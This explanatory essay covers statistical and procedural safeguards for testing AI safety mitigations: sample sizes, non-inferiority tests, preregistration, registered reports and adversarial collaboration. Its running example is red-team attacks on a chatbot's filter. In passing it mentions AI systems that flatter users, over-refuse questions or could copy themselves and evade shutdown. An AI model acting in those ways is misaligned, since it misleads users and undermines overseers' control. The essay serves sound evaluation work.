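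The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also asks people who adjust prompts to get the best performance from a model to keep their tuning items separate from their final test items. Its guide suggests starting with 70 to 80 percent of the items for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final result. Those proportions would be wasteful here, because if the final test needs 275 requests, the tester would have to collect between about 900 and 1,400 in total. The guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute numbers usually matter more, so the tester can set aside the 275 first and tune on the rest.

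The company can make the opposite mistake by ending the attacks once the result looks good. If the true success rate with the filter is 5 percent, there is a 28 percent chance that the first 50 requests will produce no more than one success. A company that stops there can report a rate of 2 percent or less. With a team of attackers, the company might end the test after a first day without a success, even though the remaining hours were the most likely to produce one.

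Checking for significance before the test is finished causes a related error. If the filter does nothing, and the tester checks the results five times at equal intervals and stops at the first "significant" difference, the chance of a false alarm is about 14 percent instead of 5. Testers who want the option of stopping early can plan five checks and require a p-value below about 0.016 at each, one standard method that keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent. A simpler rule is to fix the number of requests and the attackers' hours beforehand and use all of them.

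### Showing that a filter does no harm

The company also says that the filter doesn't make the chatbot less useful. Suppose the chatbot completes 80 percent of 200 ordinary tasks without the filter and 76 percent of another 200 with it. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 12 percentage points to a gain of 4. The test was too small to rule out a serious loss of usefulness, so it doesn't show that the filter has no effect.

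To support its claim, the company needs a non-inferiority test. Both sides first agree on a margin, the largest loss they would consider unimportant, say two points. The filter passes only if the confidence interval excludes losses of two points or more. Under this rule, a small test counts against the company, because its wide interval will nearly always include larger losses.

Such tests can require thousands of tasks. If the filter does no harm and each arm uses different tasks, the company would need about 6,300 tasks in each arm to have an 80 percent chance of passing. Using the same tasks in both arms greatly reduces the number needed, because a filter leaves most ordinary answers unchanged. If only 5 percent of tasks have a different outcome with the filter on, about 1,000 tasks are enough.

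An equivalence test is similar but has a margin on both sides, so it suits a claim that something makes no difference in either direction. A critic who says that the filter doesn't affect attacks needs one. If 10 attacks in 100 succeed without the filter and 5 in 100 with it, the interval for the reduction runs from about −2 to 12 points, which is too wide to show either that the filter works or that it makes no difference. In a very large test, a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), for example, reports two effects of 0.8 points that were significant but lay within an agreed margin of two points.

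The company can tilt the result through its choice of margin, as some sponsors of antipsychotic trials could. Careless testing also favors a finding of no difference. If the judge marks answers almost at random, the chatbot will score about the same with and without the filter, however much damage the filter does. The tester can guard against this with a positive control, such as a filter set to block too much. If the test doesn't detect a loss of usefulness with that filter, it can't show that the company's filter is harmless.

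### Three verdicts

It is better for a test to allow three verdicts: the filter works, it doesn't work, or the test hasn't decided. With only the first two, the tester has to treat weak evidence as an answer. The two sides first have to agree on how large a reduction in the attack's success rate is worth having, such as at least two percentage points. If any reduction above zero counts, a useless filter will rarely clearly fail, because its confidence interval will nearly always include some tiny benefit.

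The costs of the possible mistakes then determine how much evidence each verdict needs. Let q be the probability, given the results, that the true reduction is less than two points. If the tester says the filter works, the expected cost is q times the harm of a false pass. If the tester says it doesn't, the expected cost is 1 − q times the harm of a false failure. Saying "undecided" costs another round of testing, including the delay. When another round is cheap, this gives the following rule:

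- The filter works if q is below the cost of another round divided by the harm of a false pass.
- The filter does not work if 1 − q is below the cost of another round divided by the harm of a false failure.
- Otherwise the test is undecided.

Suppose q is the probability that the filter does not work, the harm of a false failure is 1, and the harm of another round of trials is 0.1. If the filter is meant to prevent poisonings, a false pass might be 100 times as bad as a false failure, so the filter passes only if q is below 0.1 percent. If it is meant to prevent bad language, a false pass might be only twice as bad, so the filter passes only if q is below 5 percent. In both cases the filter fails if q is above 90 percent.

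Someone with no strong opinion beforehand can estimate q from a confidence limit. For example, if the one-sided 95 percent lower limit for the reduction is two points, q is about 5 percent. Suppose the tester uses the confirmed attack on 1,000 fresh requests, with and without the filter. Without the filter, 100 attacks succeed, and the outcome differs between the two arms on 9 percent of requests, as in the middle row of the earlier table. The verdicts are then as follows.

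| Attacks that succeed with the filter on | Verdict if the danger is a poisoning | Verdict if the danger is bad language |
|---|---|---|
| 51 or fewer | Works | Works |
| 52 to 64 | Undecided | Works |
| 65 to 92 | Undecided | Undecided |
| 93 or more | Does not work | Does not work |

If the filter really halves the success rate, it has about a 94 percent chance of passing when the danger is bad language, but only a little better than an even chance when the danger is a poisoning. To raise the chance in the poisoning case to 80 percent, the tester would need about 1,500 requests. The 275 requests in the earlier table were enough to distinguish a halving from no effect, which is easier than showing with 99.9 percent confidence that the reduction is at least two points. A filter that does nothing has about a 79 percent chance of clearly failing, and most of the remaining results would be undecided.

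A filter that counts as working under this table must still pass the non-inferiority test before the company can recommend it to customers. The two sides should agree on the table in advance, no matter who will apply it, because a critic who starts out doubtful will calculate a higher q than the company from the same results.

If the result is undecided, the tester can run another round, but must combine the results of both rounds and use stricter limits to account for testing twice. Otherwise the company could repeat the test until it passed. If there is no time for another round, the result can't be left undecided, and Kaur's rule applies. For a poisoning, that rule requires the odds that the filter is inadequate to be no higher than 1 to 100, so the filter would pass with 58 or fewer successful attacks.

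## Fixing the plan before the results are known

The company and the critic now have a table of what each result would mean, but if the result is close, they may remember the details differently. The company may recall agreeing to count timeouts as failures for the attacker, and the critic may recall agreeing to leave them out. To prevent this, they can preregister the test by publicly recording the hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before they collect any data. Websites such as OSF Registries keep a dated copy of the plan. Medical researchers have preregistered trials for decades, and the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, now has over half a million entries.

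Researchers who preregister can still explore their data. If the critic notices that the filter fails mostly on requests in French, they can report this, but readers will see that nobody predicted the pattern and that it needs a new test.

A preregistered plan can still be bad, because nobody has to read it before the study starts. A registered report adds a review of the plan at that stage.

### How a registered report works

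A registered report is an article that a journal reviews and accepts in principle before the results exist. For a test of the chatbot's filter, it would go like this:

1. The researchers send the journal their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis, with no results.
2. Reviewers criticise the plan. They might object that 100 requests are too few, or that nobody has checked the judge on this chatbot. The researchers revise the plan, and the journal then promises to publish the article if they follow it.
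3. The researchers run the test and write it up, keeping anything they didn't plan separate from what they did.
4. The reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the results. They can reject the article if the researchers abandoned the plan, but not because the filter turned out to be good, bad or dull.

*The Case Against Registered Reports* (Gundersen, 2021) also describes a version of registered reports in which the journal publishes the plan as a separate article and guarantees to publish a second article with the results.

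Reviewers who see the plan before the test is run can have it enlarged if it is too small, instead of only criticizing its size afterward. Publication also no longer depends on the result, so even a failed attack on a filter can become an article. The promise of publication does less to restrain a company that wants a good result to show its customers, because the company can withdraw the article if the result is bad. Outsiders will notice the withdrawal only if the plan was public.

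### What happened in psychology

Psychologists have used registered reports long enough to study their effects. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary articles and 44 percent of the registered reports.

The figure of 96 percent is hard to believe, whatever one thinks of registered reports. Suppose that a share t of the hypotheses are true, that each study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect, and that it has a 5 percent chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist. Then:

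share of hypotheses supported = 0.80 × t + 0.05 × (1 − t)

If 44 percent of studies find support, then t, the share of hypotheses that are true, is about 52 percent, which is plausible for people testing ideas they are unsure of. But even if every hypothesis were true, only 80 percent of studies would find support. The ordinary studies found support more often than that, so either they had unusually high statistical power, or many failed hypotheses went unpublished or were changed after the results came in.

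However, registration may not explain the whole gap, because researchers choose which format to use. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, sometimes because people doubted the earlier findings, and researchers who expect to find no effect benefit most from a guarantee of publication.

For *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports compared with the standard publishing model*, Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to rate 29 registered reports and 57 comparable ordinary papers on 19 criteria. The registered reports did better on all 19, by an average of 0.46 points on a scale from −4 to +4. The advantage was 0.99 points for the rigour of the methods and 0.66 for overall quality. For novelty and creativity it was 0.13 and 0.22, small enough to be due to chance. This is some evidence against the fear that registration makes research dull. But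 careful researchers may prefer registered reports, and several members of the team worked for the Center for Open Science, which promotes registered reports.

The evidence for preregistration without review is weaker. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked 27 studies with a "preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two had followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure and nine disclosed none.

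In *Preregistration in practice* (2024), van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often calculated in advance how large a sample they needed. But they did not report fewer positive results or smaller effects, although Vaccaro cites the paper as evidence that preregistration leads to both. Review of the plan and a promise to publish probably do more to reduce bias than a dated plan that nobody compares with the article.

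### Attempts in computing

Workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 tried something close to registered reports in machine learning. Researchers submitted proposals with planned experiments but no results, and those whose proposals were accepted by reviewers then ran the experiments. The workshops showed that two rounds of review can be organised around a conference, at least on a small scale.

Gundersen's column appeared a few months after the first workshop. Despite the column's title, Gundersen admits at the end that he can't build a case against registered reports. He looked at the websites of 20 leading AI journals and found that 18 encouraged authors to share code and data but none offered registered reports.

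Gundersen acknowledges in the column that registered reports make no sense for theory, or for early experiments whose purpose is to find a hypothesis. They also take longer, which matters to someone racing to publish a new idea. Most AI conferences have a single round of review with one deadline, so a conference that accepted a plan would be left with half a paper if the authors missed the deadline for results. Gundersen therefore thinks that registered reports belong in journals.

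Delay is a particular problem for tests of mitigations, because a company may replace its filter while the reviewers are still reading the plan. The researchers could ask reviewers to approve a procedure that applies to whatever version is on sale when the test begins. They would then record the exact version that day. This approach wouldn't work if the new version needed a different kind of test.

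Gundersen also argues that AI research is not yet rigorous enough. An earlier survey found that 81 percent of papers at top AI conferences were experimental. Other researchers have failed to reproduce many published results on recommender systems and have found good reason to distrust many in reinforcement learning.

Vaccaro's template, published in 2026, is for preregistering experiments on AI models. It asks for details that a psychologist's form would leave out:

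- the exact version of each model, its settings and, for a model reached over the internet, the date of access
- the full text of every prompt, since small changes in wording can change the results
- limits on computing, time and retries
- the version and instructions of any AI judge, and what happens when it refuses to score a response
- how to treat refused or garbled responses
- every model and prompt in any check of robustness, with a commitment to report all of them

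Researchers must also report how many prompts and models they tried before registering the plan. If someone tried fifteen prompts and registered the one that gave the expected result, readers should know about the other fourteen, even if the choice wasn't improper.

Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments need preregistration more, because cost no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. The argument responds to economists who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Published code, which others consider sufficient because anyone can rerun it, lets readers repeat only the version in the paper. It doesn't show them which versions the researcher tried and dropped.

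The objection that people can cheat is harder to answer. A tester could run the whole test in an afternoon, then register whichever version worked. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to confirm that they haven't started collecting data, which makes lying riskier but doesn't prevent it. For the chatbot, an outsider could write the final requests and hand them over only after both sides had registered the plan, so that nobody could try the test on those requests first.

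### A preregistered study of AI safety scores

Gringras's study shows what preregistration can and can't do for a large safety evaluation. Developers usually measure safety by putting questions directly to a model, but customers often use the model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools or splits its work into steps. To test whether safety scores stay the same in a scaffold, Gringras put the same questions to six models directly and through three scaffolds. The questions came from four benchmarks, covering social bias, common misconceptions, needless or missing refusals, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

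Gringras registered the hypotheses, scoring and main analysis on OSF before collecting 62,808 responses, of which 60,112 remained after exclusions. Most of the excluded responses were answers to the sycophancy questions from a version of Google's Gemini that was used by mistake. A program scored about four-fifths of the responses by matching multiple-choice answers to a key. For the rest, another program removed signs of which model and scaffold had produced each response, and an AI judge then scored them with little basis for favouring any model or scaffold.

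The plan also set a margin of two percentage points, the smallest difference that Gringras thought could affect a decision to deploy a model. Two scaffolds lowered the combined safety score by 0.8 points each, which is within the margin. The third splits a question into parts, has the model answer each separately, and combines the answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points.

Because Gringras had written down predictions, readers can see which ones failed. Gringras correctly predicted that a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first would reduce sycophancy. It raised the share of responses that resisted sycophancy by 2.1 points. The other three predictions about individual benchmarks failed. One was that no scaffold would affect the benchmark on misconceptions, but the scaffold that splits questions lowered that score by 19.3 points. Without a registered plan, Gringras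 could easily have presented this drop as what the study had set out to find.

Gringras then looked for the cause and found that the scaffold usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split a question. Putting the options back recovered 40 to 91 percent of the loss for four models and none of it for a fifth model. So some of the apparent loss of safety probably came from the way the scaffold changed the questions.

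### Where the study left its plan

The most serious problem was with the sycophancy questions. Gringras had registered 500 questions from a collection published by Anthropic, but they turned out to be factual questions about AI, such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism. A wrong answer to such a question doesn't show sycophancy. Gringras filed an addendum to the registration and replaced the questions with 500 in which a user expresses an opinion and invites the model to agree. The study kept the old questions as a control, to see whether scaffolds affect simple factual recall, and reports those results too.

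This is a good way to handle a mistake, since the paper explains it and nothing was removed. But early data collection used the old questions, and the one successful prediction depends on the new ones, so that prediction deserves less credit than one tested exactly as first registered. A reviewer who opened the question file might have caught the mistake before the study began, which is a reason to prefer registered reports.

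| What Gringras registered | What happened |
|---|---|
| 500 questions on sycophancy | They tested factual knowledge, so an addendum replaced them |
| An AI judge for refusals | An earlier version of the paper used keyword rules, and the current one uses the judge |
| About 1,000 to 2,000 alternative analyses | 18 in the main set and 384 in an exploratory set |
| Up to 2,048 tokens of output with a scaffold | 1,024, because of a configuration error |
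| Five models | Six |
| A statistical model with a separate effect for each question | A simpler one that allows for repeated use of the same question |

The paper's table lists nine departures from the plan, some of which have since been corrected. The table omits the most important change, the replacement of the sycophancy questions, although the paper explains it elsewhere.

The change of scoring method shows why it helps to have a plan to return to. The keyword rules and the AI judge agreed poorly about refusals, and Gringras found that the rules would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. For example, the parts of a split-up task leaked harmful information 39.3 percent of the time under the rules but 4.4 percent under the judge. The first version used the wrong method despite registration, but the registered plan gave Gringras and everyone else a fixed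 standard for identifying the error.

Gringras also ran specification curves, which repeat an analysis under every combination of a chosen set of defensible options and show all the results in order. They counter the freedom researchers have to choose among such options, which Vaccaro illustrated with 2,430 versions of one experiment. The main curve combined three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of treating unreadable answers, for 18 analyses. The scaffold that splits questions significantly lowered safety in all of them. The exploratory curve varied nine choices, for 384 analyses. This scaffold appeared in 256 of those and lowered safety in 249, significantly in 233.

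The result for the scaffold with a critic was much less stable. The main analysis found a small loss of safety, but 74.2 percent of the analyses in the exploratory curve found a significant improvement. A researcher who chose the analysis after seeing the results could have reported either. This scaffold also had large effects in opposite directions, which partly cancel out in the average. It lowered the bias score by about 7.6 points and raised the misconceptions score by 4.1. Fixing the margin in advance didn't settle whether it should apply to the average or to each benchmark, and only 4 of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark were clearly within the margin.

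The curves also cover far fewer choices than the 29 listed in the plan. And alternative analyses cannot reveal a mistake that they all share. In a side test of commercial scaffolds, the scoring program mistook the word "I" at the start of long answers for a multiple-choice answer, which produced a false gap of 48 points between two products. Gringras found the mistake by reading the responses, and correcting it reduced the gap to 15 points. A plan for testing the chatbot's filter should therefore include reading a random sample of responses, whatever the result looks like.

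Another weakness, present from the start, was that Gringras built the test mainly with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. With that model excluded from the analysis, the scaffold that splits questions still lowered safety by 5.6 points, but the two small effects were no longer significant. Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the study with software built using a different model.

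### Proposals in alignment research

Few people who study AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have tried to set up anything like this for the whole field. In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher considered a shared database where researchers would register their plans. Ideally, it would be linked to a journal that guaranteed to publish the results. Others could avoid repeating ideas that had already failed, and AI systems might one day combine the results of thousands of small studies to predict how a new model will behave.

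Scher ended up doubting the idea. A failed project is almost no evidence against a method if the researchers applied it badly, so someone competent would have to review every entry, and such people may have more valuable work to do. Companies would keep much of their work private. Writing up failures takes time, and the rewards are small if few people respect the venue. Scher suggested more modest steps, such as offering small grants for writing up negative results or having well-known researchers argue publicly for publishing them.

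Scher also worried that a researcher who has promised to publish might find something too dangerous to publish, and that staying silent after registering could itself be a hint. A test of a filter can manage this problem with a promise that is safe to keep whatever the attackers find. The plan can promise to publish the success rates, the effort the attackers spent and the verdict, but not the attacks or the harmful answers.

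When the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal, was announced, a reader asked whether it would accept papers based on their experimental design instead of their results, a format known as registered reports. Jess Riedel, one of the journal's two managing editors, replied that the editorial board would decide but that this was probably a low priority, given the resources it would take. Riedel expected the journal's theoretical topics to suffer less from publication bias than experimental psychology does, and compared the idea to preregistering papers in numerical mathematics. Riedel also offered to listen to anyone who thought alignment research had a serious problem with publication bias.

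For theory, this is a good argument, since a proof is right or wrong whatever its author hoped. But the journal also welcomes rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in leading AI systems, and researchers who run those can choose scenarios and transcripts that support the result they hope for. With these studies, the journal faces much the same problem as psychology.

Since then, the journal has appointed a board of eight senior editors and begun to invite papers, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. It says it wants more negative results, such as impossibility proofs, counterexamples and refutations of published work. Its published criteria for acceptance are correctness, insight and value to other researchers, with no provision for accepting a plan before the results exist. The journal also rejects, without review, results about attacks and defences that don't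 engage with theory, so it would reject an ordinary test of a filter, however well planned.

Some of the Alignment Journal's other ideas would suit registered reports. The journal intends to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 per paper, with a bonus for speed. This could shorten the wait for comments on a plan, although two rounds of review would cost more than one. One reviewer of each accepted paper will also write a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses, which would be a good place to say whether the authors followed their plan.

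### When the attack has to adapt

Many security researchers would object that preregistration can't work for the tests that matter most. An adaptive attack depends on how the defence responds, so nobody can write it down beforehand. If the critic registered a list of attacks, the test would become static and the company could prepare for it. A plan that didn't let attackers adapt could have given false passes to all 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

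The objection is right about the attack but not about the rest of the test. The rules of chess don't say which moves the players will make, and nobody thinks that the players should therefore decide after the game what counts as checkmate. For the chatbot, the two sides could register the following:

| Part of the test | What to record before the attacks begin |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attackers stand in for novices with free accounts and no inside knowledge |
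| Attack budget | The number of attackers, their hours, their tools and their queries |
| Judge | Its version and instructions, and how people will check its errors |
| Success rule | How much correct detail counts as help, and how many attempts each goal gets |
| Baseline | The same version of the chatbot with the filter off |
| Decision rule | Which results mean that the filter works, does not work or needs another test |
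| Attack | How the attackers will choose what to use in the final test, but not what it is |

The company has to fix something too, namely the filter, so that the attackers face the product that customers will get.

The plan can leave the attack unspecified because the final test uses fresh requests. The attackers try whatever they like on practice requests until their time runs out. They then choose one attack by the registered rule, such as the highest success rate on the last 100 practice requests, and the tester runs it unchanged in the final test. Only the final test counts as confirmation, since all the work before the choice is exploratory.

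The meaning of "unchanged" depends on the attack. If the attack is a program that adapts its messages after each refusal, the tester should freeze the program but let the messages vary. Human attackers can't be frozen, because they keep learning during the final test. The plan can instead fix how many people take part, how they are recruited and how long each one has. The result then shows what such people can achieve in that time.

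A plan can also cover events that may not happen. Vaccaro's template lets researchers register rules of the form "if this happens, we will do that". In one example, they will switch to harder questions if a model gets more than 90 percent right in a pilot. The chatbot's testers could register that if more than 5 percent of attempts time out, they will rerun all of those attempts once, with the filter on and off. Because they choose the rule before seeing any results, they can't pick it to favour either side.

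Some of the plan, such as the final requests, has to stay secret from the company for a while. To prove later that they didn't change the secret parts, the testers save them in a file, run it through a standard program that turns it into a short code called a hash, and publish only the hash. Changing a single letter in the file would give a different hash. When the test is over, the testers give the file to people who have agreed to keep it secure. Those people can run the same program and check that the result matches the published hash.

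### Keeping a log of changes

Any plan for a test of this kind will probably have to change in some way. A company may withdraw a model halfway through, or the judge may misread a common type of answer. The testers should record each change when they make it, including the date, the original plan, what they did instead and why. Most importantly, they should record whether the person who decided on the change had already seen any results. A change made before anyone has seen results is usually harmless and needs only a dated addendum. If someone has already seen results, the testers should still carry out the original analysis if they can, and report the new one beside it.

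The attackers also need to keep a log. They don't have to justify changing the attack, but readers need to know how many approaches they tried, how long each took and when they stopped improving. A program can record most of this automatically. If an attack succeeds after days of steady work, the log prevents the company from dismissing it as a lucky guess and critics from claiming it was quick to find.

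Suppose that on the second day the attackers discover that the chatbot accepts uploaded files, which the plan never mentioned. The critic says any novice could upload a file, and the company says the test was about typed requests. The testers log the discovery and run the final test twice, once with typed requests only and once with uploads also allowed. Without the filter, 100 of the 1,000 fresh requests succeed in each version. With the filter on, 40 succeed when attackers can only type and 70 when they can also upload files. Under the table both sides agreed on, the filter works against typed requests, but the result is undecided when uploads are allowed.

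## Having opponents design the test together

If the company alone writes the plan for testing its filter, it can register weak attackers and a lenient judge, and the filter can pass falsely even if the company follows the plan exactly. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree about the answer design the study together, so each side can object to the other's choices before either has a result to defend.

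The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the name, and in 2001 he and two colleagues presented the method as new. That November they published an erratum apologising to Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke, who had used much the same method in 1988 to settle a dispute about setting goals.

### Linda and the bank tellers

Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, another psychologist, disagreed about why people get a well-known puzzle wrong. People read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. Most judge her more likely to be a bank teller and active feminist than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people make this mistake, called the conjunction effect, because they judge by resemblance. Hertwig thought some of them misread "and", because "bank tellers and active feminists" can mean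 everyone in either group, as "friends and colleagues" does on a guest list.

In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda would fit one description. The conjunction effect is present if the group asked about feminist bank tellers gives a clearly higher average than the group asked about bank tellers. Hertwig proposed a clearer wording, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", and predicted that it would make the effect disappear. Kahneman accepted the wording but predicted that the effect would remain.

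In the first experiment, participants also made an estimate for one unrelated job. The two sides had agreed that each could then propose one more experiment. Hertwig's experiment had no unrelated items, and Kahneman's had five.

| Experiment | Average for "bank tellers" | Average with "and" | Average with "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint design, one unrelated item | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Hertwig's, no unrelated items | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
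| Kahneman's, five unrelated items | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Hertwig and Kahneman each got the result they had predicted in their own experiment. Working alone, each could have published a clean confirmation. Together they found that whether the clearer wording worked depended on the unrelated items, which neither had thought important. Both had also expected a third wording, "bank tellers who are feminists", to remove the effect, but in the first experiment it did not.

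They still disagreed at the end and wrote separate interpretations. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman accepted that under some conditions people do not judge by resemblance. A later replication, summarised in FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, found the effect for Linda but not for a second character, James, and found no support for Hertwig's explanation.

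### The steps

Mellers and colleagues ended with a protocol of eight suggestions. The Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania, led by Cory Clark with Philip Tetlock, has since published a shorter set of rules. Together they come to roughly this:

1. **State the disagreement.** Each side describes the other's position until the other accepts the description as fair.
2. **Find a study on which the sides differ.** Both must agree that it is a fair test and that it could change their minds. Clark calls these the "conditions of falsifiability" in Berger's *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off* (2022). Each side has to name a possible result that would make it modify its view at least slightly.
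3. **Fix the predictions.** The arbiter records them, along with how each side would interpret a result it does not expect. The sides can then register the whole plan.
4. **Run the study.** The arbiter controls the data. Everyone accepts in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more.
5. **Publish together, whoever wins.** The article gives a shared account of the results, followed by separate comments whose length the sides agreed beforehand. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other and explain what happened.

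The second step, having opponents design the test together, guards against self-serving definitions, which registration can't do. Clark, Costello and colleagues (2022) argue in *Keep your enemies close* that open-science rules leave researchers free to pick definitions that protect their favourite theories. For example, a company could register a definition of "harmful answer" that covers only complete, correct recipes for poison. No registry would object to that definition, but a critic who had to sign the same plan would.

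### Why few people change their minds

Kahneman's first attempt to settle a disagreement by experiment was with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. He would design a study, and she would agree beforehand that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When the study produced that result, she would find a convincing reason within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she tested his theory. In a lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman describes coming up with these explanations as gaining "15 IQ points".

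His explanation is that people reason forwards from a theory to what it predicts. Reconciling the theory with an unwelcome result would take an extra assumption, and before the study it is easier to concede provisionally than to look for one. Once they know the result, they can find that assumption much more easily by working backwards. When they go back on their word, they sincerely believe they have only just noticed a flaw in the test.

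Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 people from 13 adversarial collaborations for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. When asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said that the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their minds enough.

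Most participants nevertheless thought the work was better than their other research, and none thought it was worse. Of the 29 who replied, 27 would do it again, though nine of those had reservations. Most reported little or no personal conflict. But all 29 came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, and nobody who had abandoned a project replied, so the survey probably makes the experience look better than it usually is.

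Designing a test together can be useful even if the opponents rarely change their minds. In all three of Kahneman's collaborations that involved experiments, both sides made predictions that failed. He was disappointed at first but came to think this was a good outcome. Researchers working alone tend to choose experiments that their theory will survive, often without realising it, whereas an opponent pushes for experiments it might fail. Other people can then see which theory needs more and more excuses, even if its author can't. In the chatbot example, the people who most need to learn from the test are the company's customers, who have no theory to defend.

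### Two theories of consciousness

A far larger collaboration, the Cogitate Consortium, compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this process. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a network of neurons influences itself, and its supporters think the relevant network is mostly at the back of the brain. Planning began in 2018, according to The New York Times (2025). Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the protocol, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023), more than two years before the full results came out.

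*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports those results. Leading supporters of both theories helped choose the predictions and set the criteria for passing and failing. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance scanners in 120 of them, with magnetic sensors around the head in 102, and with electrodes already implanted in the brain in 34 patients with epilepsy.

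| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where is information about what a person sees? | At the back, with the front adding nothing. This held. | Also at the front. This held for the kind of picture, but mostly not for which way it faced. |
| What happens while a picture stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture. This met the agreed criteria, though information about orientation faded early. | The front responds when the picture appears and again when it disappears. Only the response to its appearance was there. |
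| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts. This failed. | The front and the areas that recognise faces and objects, briefly. This failed on the registered measure but held on an exploratory one. |

One of the two most serious failures is more convincing than the other. None of the 655 electrodes at the front showed the double response that workspace theory predicts. The same analysis found that response at ten electrodes elsewhere, which served as a positive control by showing that the analysis could detect it. The evidence for the missing synchronisation at the back is weaker, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front.

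Kahneman had predicted that the theorists would go back on their commitment to take unwelcome results seriously, and they partly did. Supporters of integrated information theory accepted that their prediction about synchronisation had failed, but blamed the shortage of electrodes and suggested that the synchronisation might occur at other frequencies. The consortium also lists the electrode shortage as a possible cause, so they may be right about that. Supporters of workspace theory published their own reading of the data too, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026). The consortium declined to name a winner and printed each side's comments beside its own. Another team, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, has published a plan to test the same theories in monkeys and mice (*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, 2026).

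The angriest dispute came from outside the team, which announced its first results in June 2023. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory "pseudoscience" (The Conversation, *Nobody knows how consciousness works*). Some signatories objected to news coverage that treated it as a leading theory (Scientific American, *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*). In *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (2025), Klincewicz, Cheng and other critics argued that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle.

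The critics had never agreed to the rules, so the agreement couldn't bind them. They also had a reasonable objection to what the study tested. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested where in the brain each theory places consciousness, not its mathematical or computational core, so a theorist can give up the location and keep the theory. Even so, the collaboration got both sides to commit publicly to predictions that could fail, and several failed. Before that, according to Ferrante and colleagues, support for a theory had often depended on the methods its testers chose.

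### Forecasting AI catastrophe

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, published *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, an adversarial collaboration on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The participants were 11 specialists who were worried about this and 11 sceptics, most of them generalists with excellent records in forecasting contests. For eight weeks in 2023 they read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most.

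Neither group moved far towards the other. At the end, the typical worried participant put the risk at 20 percent and the typical sceptic at 0.12 percent. One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

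The groups disagreed about what would happen in the longer term, and about broader matters such as how much evidence an extraordinary prediction needs. Their expectations for the next few years were fairly similar, and the institute concluded that poor engagement or misunderstanding didn't explain the disagreement. These explanations are tentative because only 22 people took part, but they suggest that the method works best when the sides disagree about something they can observe soon, such as whether novices can get past a filter in a weekend.

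### Near misses in AI safety

Nobody seems to have published a full adversarial collaboration on an AI mitigation in 2025 or 2026. Several exercises had some of the features.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results that August. As rivals, they had little reason to be gentle. But each company chose its own tests, and neither had to say beforehand what result would change its mind. In OpenAI's test of whether models invent facts, Anthropic's models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Which behaviour is safer depends on how bad a refusal is compared with a false answer, and the two companies would have had to settle that first if they had designed the test together.

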